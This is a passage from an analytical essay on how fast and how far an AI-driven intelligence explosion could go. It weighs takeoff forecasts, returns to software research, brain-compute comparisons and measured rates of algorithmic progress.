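The argument assumes that AI can find the remaining improvements with reasonable effort. That assumption may be wrong because returns fall. If they fall in a straight line from a starting value *r*, progress stops accelerating after covering a fraction 1 − 1/*r* of the distance to the ceiling. This is 17% of the way if *r* is 1.2, 50% if it is 2 and 72% if it is 3.6. After that, progress continues but slows down. The software may still get close to its ceiling eventually, as the argument claims, but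 the duration test requires it to get there within a stated time.

Research could also settle on a local optimum, a design that is better than any small variation of it but much worse than some very different design. Evolution gets stuck this way because it can't plan ahead. Davidson and Houlden give the example of a nerve in giraffes that runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it started. AI researchers could plan ahead and start from scratch, so they would be less likely to get stuck. But a completely new design might need years of work or a lot of compute before it outperformed the old one. The model leaves out the possibility that current methods stop improving or that AI discovers something radically better. Davidson and Houlden say it therefore underestimates the chances of very small and very large explosions.

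A third difficulty is that experiments require resources. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that this would probably end a software-only explosion early. They calculate that, with the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7, the explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

With Davidson and Houlden's median values, acceleration ends even earlier under this assumption. If labour and compute start with equal weights and the elasticity is 0.7 instead of 1, progress stops accelerating when software has slightly more than doubled. For acceleration to last through a tenfold improvement, *r* would have to start at about 1.8. Software would still improve after the acceleration ended, so an early end limits the speed of progress more than the final level of software.

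Erdil and Barnett offer two more pieces of evidence. Of the software fields they consider, AI has had the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that progress depends on experiments. But this doesn't show whether extra researchers could make up for a lack of compute, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Researchers have also automated much of their work already, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and coding tools, and science hasn't sped up dramatically. This is weak evidence about full automation, because people still did the remaining tasks and could have limited the overall pace. Erdil and Barnett accept that the evidence is low quality and that AI research could be an exception, but they think a software-only explosion is unlikely by default.

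Their argument is a good reason to doubt that *r* will stay high with fixed compute, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the limit of one order of magnitude. That limit depends on the elasticity, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI research itself were 2.58 and roughly zero.

Finally, people could stop the explosion deliberately. A company might pause to investigate a dangerous model, or a government might order it to. The simulation model excludes this possibility, so its forecasts apply only if nobody intervenes. A halt leaves the gap where it was, although the explosion may resume later or continue at a competitor.

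These objections show that the existence of better algorithms isn't a reason to expect *r* to remain above 1 until very near the ceiling. The argument needs another reason, though the objections don't show that an explosion must stop early.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), who worked on *AI 2027*, estimate how long people would need to get from each capability milestone to the next without AI's help or additional compute. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work, and simulate how long it would take as that speed-up grows.

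They start with a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

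| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up from AI during the step | Time between median dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 5 months |

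The second step converts years of human research into months. If the speed-up rises exponentially from 25 to 250 as the work proceeds, 19 years of human research takes about three and a half months, close to the four months in the forecast.

The whole takeoff lasts about a year at the median, but given a superhuman coder in March 2027, the 80% interval for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100. For the last step alone, the 80% interval for how long humans would need runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

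Davidson and Houlden translate this forecast very roughly into ten years of AI progress in 13 months, and their model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress. The two forecasts therefore overlap considerably, although the AI 2027 median is well towards the fast end of Davidson and Houlden's range.

The forecast includes diminishing returns, but it stops at ASI and doesn't estimate how much more efficient the software could become after that. It can therefore help with the duration test if ASI is the endpoint, but not with the test of how close the algorithms are to optimal.

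### The AI Futures model

In December 2025, the same team, the AI Futures Project, published a replacement called the *AI Futures Model*, which has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, it matches the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research and keeps improving until it levels off near the limits of intelligence.

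Unlike the other two models, this one lets compute grow during the explosion. It also focuses on research taste because, when experiments are scarce, choosing better ones keeps helping after faster coding soon stops helping much. The outcome depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves relative to how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes less time than the last, even without more compute or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. With its median values, each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before. Doubling times shorten in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

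If the first doubling takes a month and nothing else contributes, ten doublings take about three months when each takes 30% less time than the last, but 26 months when each takes 20% more. Progress in the simulations is faster than this in the second case because they include growing compute and some further gains from coding.

With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to ASI within a year, and 43% within three years. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the AI 2027 median.

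The model's estimates of how long a takeoff lasts are easier to defend than its estimates of when one starts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises it for being extremely sensitive to how the length of the coding tasks that AI can do will grow. Changing one parameter for this growth can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. This mostly affects when the takeoff starts, but it can also affect how long it lasts, because earlier takeoffs in the model also tend to be faster.

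The AI Futures Project ignores the limits of intelligence when it works out whether the doublings get faster, because it says these limits usually slow the path to ASI only somewhat. If this is right, AI typically becomes superintelligent well before its software nears the ceiling. A takeoff that reaches ASI in a year could still leave a large optimality gap, and would then need a much longer final phase to close it.

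Kokotajlo, who helped build both models, doubts that new data will settle the matter soon. He wrote in December 2025 that disagreements about how to model a takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular parameters. Davidson and Houlden's model illustrates this. With the same starting values, two plausible shapes for the slowdown lead to completely different conclusions about whether an explosion could meet the two-part definition.

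## Estimating the room left from the human brain

The human brain can learn to human level, so comparing its compute with an AI's gives a minimum for the AI's optimality gap. Estimating the whole gap also requires guessing how much better than the brain an algorithm could be.

Davidson and Houlden added two estimates to get the range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in their simulations. They think that the first AI able to automate all AI research will be 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than the brain, and that the brain is another 4 to 10 below the ceiling on learning efficiency.

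### From an AI researcher to the brain

The first estimate starts from what Davidson and Houlden call a very toy calculation. They assume that training the AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP and that a human brain uses 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning, so the AI is four orders of magnitude less efficient. Because both numbers are uncertain, they widen this to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. They also assume that, once trained, the AI needs no more compute than a human expert to do the same work, so the whole difference in efficiency comes from training.

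Any figure for brain compute in FLOP is a conversion, because brains don't perform floating-point operations. One method is to count synapses, the connections between neurons, of which the brain has about 10¹⁴. If a signal crosses each one about once a second, that makes 10²³ signals in 30 years, or 10²³ FLOP at one operation per signal. But most connections are idle at any moment, and AI chips are built to calculate every connection whether or not it is active. If a chip needs 100 operations for every signal in the brain, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP.

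| Compute for a human lifetime of learning | Minimum gap for an AI trained with 10²⁸ FLOP | Total gap if the ceiling is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 5 | 9 to 15 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 | 7 to 13 |

The choice of conversion therefore changes the minimum gap by two orders of magnitude. The total should change less than the table suggests, because the least compute that any algorithm needs doesn't depend on how we measure brains. If the brain uses less compute than we thought, it is also closer to the ceiling, so the range of 4 to 10 should be lower.

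The AI's training compute matters just as much. If researchers have already found better methods and the first automated researcher takes only 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the minimum gap is 1 with the higher brain estimate and 3 with the lower one.

Animals inherit much of what they need through a small genome, which guides the growth of circuits that can do complex things with little experience. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* calls this a "genomic bottleneck". The 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced this genome, but the optimality test also leaves out the compute used to discover an algorithm. The comparison is therefore fair as long as the AI may start with an equally long program. Davidson and Houlden put the limit on what the genome can encode at about 10⁹ bits, far too little to store a lifetime of learned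 answers.

### From the brain to the ceiling

For the second estimate, Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which an AI could learn more efficiently than a person.

| Source of improvement | Reason | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| More data | People don't live long enough to train such a large brain fully | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More relevant data | An AI researcher spends at most about eight hours a day learning things relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
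| Better data | Most material is far from the clearest possible, and AI could add examples of superhuman work | 3 to 300 times |
| Fewer physical constraints | Signals in the brain are slow, and each synapse can learn only from its neighbours | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best human traits | People differ widely in ability, and nobody has all the best mutations | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome limits how complicated the algorithm can be | 3 to 30 times |
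| Better coordination | AIs could share their internal states directly instead of using language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying all the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the high end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. This judgement lowers the central estimate, the midpoint of the range, from 9 to 7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 100.

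The widest range is for more data and comes from Chinchilla scaling, DeepMind's 2022 rule for training language models. Under this rule, a model makes the best use of its compute if it learns from about 20 pieces of data for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. If synapses are parameters and each second of life supplies one piece of data, the brain has 10¹⁴ parameters but only 10⁹ pieces of data. It would need 63 million years of life to meet the rule. On these assumptions, a smaller network that learned from more data could match the brain with much less compute. Davidson and Houlden report a calculated saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude.

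This saving is hard to believe. Putting the same numbers into DeepMind's published formula gives an equivalent network with only about 250 million parameters, trained on roughly eight billion pieces of data. GPT-2 was six times as large and far below human level. The formula evidently doesn't describe how brains learn, so we can't use it to estimate how much they would gain from longer training. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a completely different rule, though they still find it very plausible that short lives leave it undertrained.

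Counting one piece of data per second is also arbitrary. In the discussion of *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), one participant estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. If each second of sight counted as two million pieces of data, the brain would meet the Chinchilla rule and this source of improvement would disappear.

The first three rows concern data and together supply up to 8.5 of the 14 orders of magnitude. Refusing to count a better dataset as a better algorithm would therefore remove more than half of the possible room. That would be odd if Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is right that most software progress so far may have come from better data. But AI may need a lot of compute to produce such data, and the test would have to count that compute.

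Some of the other rows fit the optimality test poorly, because for them the paper estimates gains in capability, not savings in compute. For example, better coordination lets a team of AIs achieve more, which is different from letting one AI reach the same level with less training. Davidson and Houlden also suggest that, in the limit, programmers could write knowledge directly into an AI instead of having the AI learn it, but a cap on the length of the initial program would restrict this.

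### Why 300 times and not three million?

The list doesn't explain why better data should give at most a 300-fold gain, rather than 3,000-fold or three-million-fold, or why a better learning algorithm should give at most a 30-fold gain. Known physical limits on computation rule out very little here.

Davidson says these figures are guesses. He asked people with relevant expertise how AI could improve on the brain and how large each gain might be, then had others review the results. The 3-to-30 range for a better algorithm covers every improvement that nobody thought of separately, and he considers it especially poorly grounded. He has since accepted that the uncertainty is probably larger than the paper's range allows. According to the paper, two of the seven gains could plausibly exceed their upper estimates.

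He still thinks the exercise was informative, because the experts could have failed to think of any large improvement on the brain, but they thought of several. One reason for caution about the top of the range is that Davidson and Houlden found no recorded gain in training efficiency much larger than two orders of magnitude in three years for models at the level of GPT-2.

The objection seems right about the upper end, and it makes the optimality test very hard to apply. Even within the published range, an AI that had improved its software by ten orders of magnitude might have reached the ceiling or might be six orders of magnitude below it. If the true range is wider, the AI could be even further away.

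### Energy, circuits and learning

People often call the brain efficient or inefficient without saying at what. It can use energy very efficiently and still be a poor learner, or the reverse.

The brain does well on energy efficiency, the number of operations a system performs per unit of energy. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues write in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (2026) that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI for a lifetime of learning. According to The Transmitter, a conversation with a chatbot draws at least 100 times as much power as a human brain. This doesn't affect the optimality gap, which is measured in operations, not energy.

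Yudkowsky has argued that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, and that AI could therefore be far more efficient. The counterargument is that the brain runs about 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per signal. A millionfold saving would leave 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which may be too little for a conventional computer to do the equivalent work reliably. This dispute concerns future hardware rather than algorithms.

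Circuit efficiency is how few parts and steps a system needs for a basic operation, such as combining thousands of inputs into one signal. It bears on the gap only indirectly, because a brain could perform every basic operation in the fewest possible steps and still waste most of those steps on a bad way of learning.

Learning efficiency comes closest to what the test measures, but it can mean learning from little data or learning with little compute. A person encounters perhaps a few hundred million words while growing up, and leading language models learn from trillions, so the difference in data is at least four orders of magnitude. The difference in compute is much smaller. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 20 times the usual estimate for a brain, though GPT-4 fell well short of human ability in many areas.

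The optimality test measures compute, so an algorithm that needs less data is closer to optimal only if it also uses fewer operations. Needing less data may matter more for the duration test. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that superhuman AI researchers will invent an algorithm that can learn a job from no more examples than a person needs, so companies could collect the data in a few months. The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that AI would find it quickly.

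### The case that little room remains

Some sceptics of a fast intelligence explosion think that the brain's way of learning is already close to the best available, and that AI researchers have largely rediscovered it. Nervous systems have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and similar solutions have appeared in distantly related animals. Engineers then found that large neural networks trained on a lot of data also work best for AI. If evolution and AI research reached similar methods through very different searches, a method that is many orders of magnitude better is probably very hard to find or doesn't exist.

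They add that engineers tend to use up the easy improvements quickly. Programmers need only a few years to get most of what they can from a new games console, and no programmer, however clever, could make a modern game run on a console from the 1970s. On this view, software for learning might still improve by a few orders of magnitude, but AI may need most of that gain just to reach human level.

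Even if all this is right about the brain, AI could still be far from its own ceiling. Suppose the brain's algorithm is exactly optimal and running it on AI chips takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. A human-level AI trained with 10²⁸ FLOP would still be 2 to 4 orders of magnitude from optimal. The gap would be close to zero only if AI first reached human level with about as much compute as the brain uses.

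Two facts also weaken the convergence argument. Engineers took the idea of neural networks from biology, so their search was not independent, and evolution could use only what grows from cells. Davidson and Houlden point out that the brain can't reuse the same connection in many places or update all its connections at once in response to an error, both of which are standard in current AI.

Another reply is that performance on research tasks for a given amount of compute matters more for an intelligence explosion than these kinds of efficiency. Aircraft may still use more energy than birds to carry a kilogram the same distance, but they are far more useful for transport. Research performance can vary enormously between brains of about the same size and energy use. For example, anyone who would choose 1,000 Einsteins over 10,000 average scientists thinks one Einstein is worth more than ten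 average scientists.

Sceptics can argue that much of this variation comes from harmful mutations, early training and luck. If so, the best scientists show what the human brain's design allows when little goes wrong, and the limit might not be far above them. This is possible, though nothing about Einstein's brain suggests that it was the limit.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but broadly similar in structure, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. Yet humans have developed farming, science and computers, which suggests that modest changes to a brain can produce enormous gains in ability. This also counts against the claim that human brains are close to optimal, since an observer six million years ago could have made the same claim about ape brains.

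The main objection is that individual humans may not be much cleverer than apes. On this view, language made the difference by letting people pass on what they learn, so that each generation starts with the knowledge of the ones before. If that was a one-off transition, AI can't repeat it, because AI already learns from human writing.

But there is no obvious reason it should be the last transition of its kind. Language transmits only a small part of what an expert knows, and most of the rest is lost when the expert dies. An AI can copy everything it has learned, and the copies might be able to merge what each has learned separately. People also had fire and stone tools, and probably language, long before the first farms, so later inventions must have mattered too.

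The comparison between chimpanzees and humans suggests that small changes in design can suddenly raise ability, which matters for how long an intelligence explosion lasts. It can't tell us how far algorithms are from optimal. No number of chimpanzees would discover calculus, so we can't compare the compute they would need with the compute humans needed.

### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

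In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that current AI uses the wrong algorithm. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack, and his main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and he believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to describe the rest of the body. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so there is still an important learning algorithm to discover.

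Byrnes expects that this algorithm could train a human-level AI with a thousandth of the compute used for leading language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten high-end AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could complete in a little over three weeks. If an AI researcher took 10²⁸ FLOP to train, the gap would be at least 5.7 orders of magnitude, even without improving on the brain.

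He also expects the change to be sudden. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will need at most about 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. Going from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent would take between zero and two years. AI wouldn't have to improve itself for this to happen, because people would already have found the algorithm that matters.

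An explosion of this kind might be short enough to pass the duration test and still not count as recursive self-improvement, since human researchers would have caused most of it. It would also leave less for AI to improve afterwards, because finding the brain's algorithm would close much of the gap to optimal algorithms at once. Only the room for improvement beyond the brain would remain, and its size is uncertain.

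Most of the objections in the comments on the post are about how sudden the change would be. One commenter expects weaker versions to come first. An early version might need 1,000 times the brain's compute, or about 10²⁷ FLOP on the usual estimate. Companies would run it on their largest clusters and combine it with language models. The commenter expects that somebody would use a much larger cluster to automate a big part of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

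The same commenter points out that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. A guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of today's language models, but researchers needed years to develop it. He also disputes Byrnes's analogy with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Byrnes thinks reaching the level of a skilled human was most of the work and going far beyond it was easy. The commenter estimates that in Go, going from skilled to far beyond human level took 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that matches top human experts in general, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to bring a smaller gain, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, an equally large improvement would take about 40,000 times as much compute.

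A further objection is that evolution keeps a change only if it is useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many separate innovations, perhaps 20, each of which made some animal a little more capable. If each is hard to discover, progress could be gradual. Another commenter replies that people copying a finished design may not add the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who takes apart a steam engine and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

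The cortex is good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that it is easy to find, since decades of neuroscience haven't found it. Byrnes and the sceptics who see little room left for improvement can agree that the brain learns about as well as anything could. They disagree about whether today's neural networks already learn in essentially the same way. If the networks do, their efficiency should improve in modest steps and then level off. Otherwise, a large improvement could remain undiscovered, and the record of past progress might not show any sign of it until somebody finds it.

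## The measured record of algorithmic progress

The most widely used estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If so, the methods of 2012 were at least 4.3 orders of magnitude from optimal at that level. Such figures are much less useful for estimating how far today's methods are from optimal, and even the rate of progress depends on what people measure.

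### How fast efficiency has risen

The 22,000-fold estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch, who compared 231 language models in 2024. Tadepalli quotes their central result that the required compute halves every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain a year, which most people round to three. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the yearly gain could be from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 15 years at the fastest of these rates and 48 at the slowest.

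As Cunningham and colleagues explain, these studies estimate how much the growth in training compute should have improved AI, and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. This method can give the wrong answer if training compute tended to grow at the same time as methods improved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might make the estimate of total algorithmic progress about ten times smaller.

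Other studies fix a level of performance and track how much compute or time it takes to reach it. OpenAI found that matching AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition system, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Cunningham and colleagues write that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They give no source for this figure, and a fall in training time implies an equal fall in compute only if the hardware stays the same.

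| What researchers measured | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Training compute for image classification, across many models | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Training time to match GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Training compute for language models | 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 2.7-fold |
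| Compute to run open-weight language models at a fixed score on science questions | 2024–2025 | 7 months | 3.2-fold |
| Training compute for machine translation | A few years | 4 to 6 months | 4- to 8-fold |

The fastest rate that Eth and Davidson collected is for the video game Dota, where training efficiency doubled every 25 days. They note that the analyses of games and translation were rougher and covered shorter periods than the analysis of image recognition. Such a rate is unlikely to last, because it would increase efficiency more than 10,000-fold in a year.

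The estimates also differ because studies include different parts of AI development. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process, including later training and better data.

Prices have fallen even faster. According to Tadepalli, the price of a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. But prices also reflect cheaper chips and companies' pricing decisions. Companies can lower running costs by spending more on training a model, or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). By one estimate, cutting the running cost by one order of magnitude this way requires raising the training cost by one or two.

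Distillation also makes it easier to catch up with an existing AI than to reach a new level first, because the first developer has no better model to copy. If an optimality test counted only the compute used to run a model, these savings would look like better algorithms even if total compute had gone up. So the test has to include the compute used to train the distilled model, and probably a share of the compute that trained the larger one.

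### Why the size of the budget matters

Using a single yearly rate means assuming that a new method saves the same share of compute on a small training run as on a large one. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and retrained it after replacing one modern component at a time with its older equivalent. Most of the modern components saved less than half the compute.

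The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Including estimates from other work for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and networks that use only some of their parts at a time brings the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

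Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets.

This happens whenever one method improves faster than another as compute grows. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to $C^{-a}$ with the old method and $C^{-b}$ with the new one, where *C* is training compute and *b* is larger than *a*. To match a new model trained with *C*, the old method needs an amount proportional to $C^{b/a}$. The new method therefore saves a factor of

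$$f(C) = kC^{\,b/a-1}$$

where *k* is a constant. If *b* is 20% larger than *a*, the factor grows tenfold with every five orders of magnitude of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012 at the compute budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule, which corrected an earlier rule that gave models too little data for their size, contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else in their reconstruction adds only a factor of 2.6. The gains from Transformers and the Chinchilla rule both grow with the compute budget, and together they account for 88% of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude.

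The optimality gap therefore depends on the compute budget. On these figures, an LSTM's gap is at least 0.9 orders of magnitude at the smallest scale tested, but at least 3.5 at the scale of 2023. An AI could also come close to optimal on tasks that need little training and stay far from optimal on harder ones. There may be no single best algorithm for all budgets, since one that does worse than its rivals in small experiments could beat them in large ones. Researchers who could run only small experiments would probably reject such an algorithm.

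The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline used for comparison. If developers invented nothing new and kept training the same modern design with ever more compute, its efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but would not grow relative to an ordinary Transformer.

These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2. Researchers have also put much less effort into tuning large LSTMs, so better tuning might remove part of the Transformer's growing advantage. The reconstruction also leaves a factor of 6.5 in Ho and colleagues' total unexplained. The 700-fold gain at the level of GPT-2, if it is right, suggests that fairly small models have also benefited considerably, though it covers later years and may include improvements that Gundlach and colleagues didn't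 test.

Still, the dependence on scale matters for an explosion that runs on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with an equation in which better algorithms stop helping once they are good enough for the available compute, until more chips are added. In that case, the historical rate of progress would greatly overstate what automated researchers could achieve with software alone.

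Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation, which is that growing budgets gave researchers good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If budgets stopped growing, researchers could look for methods suited to the compute they had. Robin Hanson proposed a different link between computers and algorithms on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2013. He argued that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most are hard to explore until computers improve. On that view, chips limit the discovery of better algorithms, even algorithms that would work at any scale.

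### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers estimate *r*, the returns to software research, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every 8 months and effort every 12, *r* is 1.5. The method assumes that both have been growing steadily, and that AIs doing research would face the same diminishing returns as human researchers.

Most of the published values come from people at Epoch, including Ege Erdil and colleagues in 2024 and Ho and Whitfill in 2025.

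| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision, 2025 estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Not given |
| Linear programming (optimising under linear constraints) | 1.1 | Not given |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | Not given |

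Eth and Davidson also give a very rough estimate of *r* for algorithms in general. Efficiency typically improved by 28% a year on large datasets, and the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, so *r* would be about 4.

They give the most weight to computer vision and language models. Adding new capabilities and improvements made after training, each of which could double *r*, gives a range of 1 to 4 for recent AI research. For fixed hardware, they lower the range to 0.5 to 2, for the same reasons Davidson and Houlden lower theirs.

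This range includes values on both sides of the threshold. An *r* below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but progress can still be fast at first. Suppose full automation has cut the time for the first doubling to one month, and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. With an *r* of 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last.

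The largest problem with these estimates is that people disagree about both the rate of efficiency growth and the research effort it is divided by. The next table divides several published rates by three measures of research effort that Tadepalli mentions.

| Efficiency gain per year | Staff at leading AI companies (2.4-fold a year) | Staff and compute for experiments (3.2-fold a year) | Research and engineering staff across the sector (1.23-fold a year) |
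|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold: the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that doesn't depend on scale | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2.1-fold: their total at frontier scale | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 2.5-fold: Tadepalli's central rate | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 10-fold: the highest estimate for the whole process | 2.7 | 2.0 | 11 |

The results range from 0.1 to 11, although no single row or column is obviously unreasonable. Staff at leading companies is a natural measure if those companies made most of the discoveries. If they mainly adopted ideas from the wider field, the slower growth of the whole sector is more relevant. The periods also differ, because the staff figures for leading companies start in late 2022 and most of the efficiency figures go back to 2012.

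### Efficiency and capability measured separately

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability because, in his model, progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

His efficiency return is *r* applied to the compute needed to run AI, since that determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support. He gives half the weight to the estimate for open-weight models in the first table, which measures running compute but covers only a short period. He splits the rest equally among Ho and colleagues' estimate, the estimate for image classification, and the small part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that doesn't depend on scale. The combined rate is 2.5-fold a year. Dividing it by the growth of staff at leading companies gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

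The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers how quickly AI is taking them over in three steps:

1. The length of task that AI can complete half the time, as METR measures it, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli credits 46% of the growth to software and the rest to compute.
2. He uses 96 tasks with measured human completion times to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. By his estimate, each doubling of the length that AI can handle automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.
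3. As the share of human work shrinks, people hold back the rest of the research less. A doubling of research effort raises the limit they impose on total output about 11-fold.

An 11-fold rise is about three and a half doublings, so the capability return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return is lower than the capability return in 80% of Tadepalli's simulated cases, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Efficiency is the only obstacle to an explosion in 37% of cases, compared with 7% for capability.

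The second step is probably the weakest. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so the data can't show much about projects that last weeks. Using all tasks longer than one hour instead lowers the capability return to about 1.4, which is still above the efficiency return. If, in addition, AI can't compensate at all for a shortage of human work, the capability return falls to about 0.5 and capability becomes the bottleneck.

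An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulated cases, but Tadepalli warns that this share isn't a probability. The share depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest progress lead to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. AI companies could therefore remove much of this uncertainty by publishing how much compute their systems need for a fixed set of tasks each year.

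Both returns affect how long an explosion lasts, but only efficiency gains reduce the optimality gap on a fixed set of tasks. An AI that took over more kinds of research without doing any of them more efficiently would be no closer to optimal on the kinds it already did.

### What happened in older fields

The record of algorithmic progress is much longer in other areas of computer science than in language models. The largest study of that record, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), grouped algorithms into families that solve the same problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in completely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of families had improved at least as much as computer hardware.

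Eth and Davidson summarise similarly uneven results for very large datasets. Nearly half of the algorithm families had barely improved, about a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year on average. The study's companion site, Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, covers 113 families and warns that a few case studies are unlikely to represent the whole field. The same caution applies to AI, where most estimates come from language models and image recognition.

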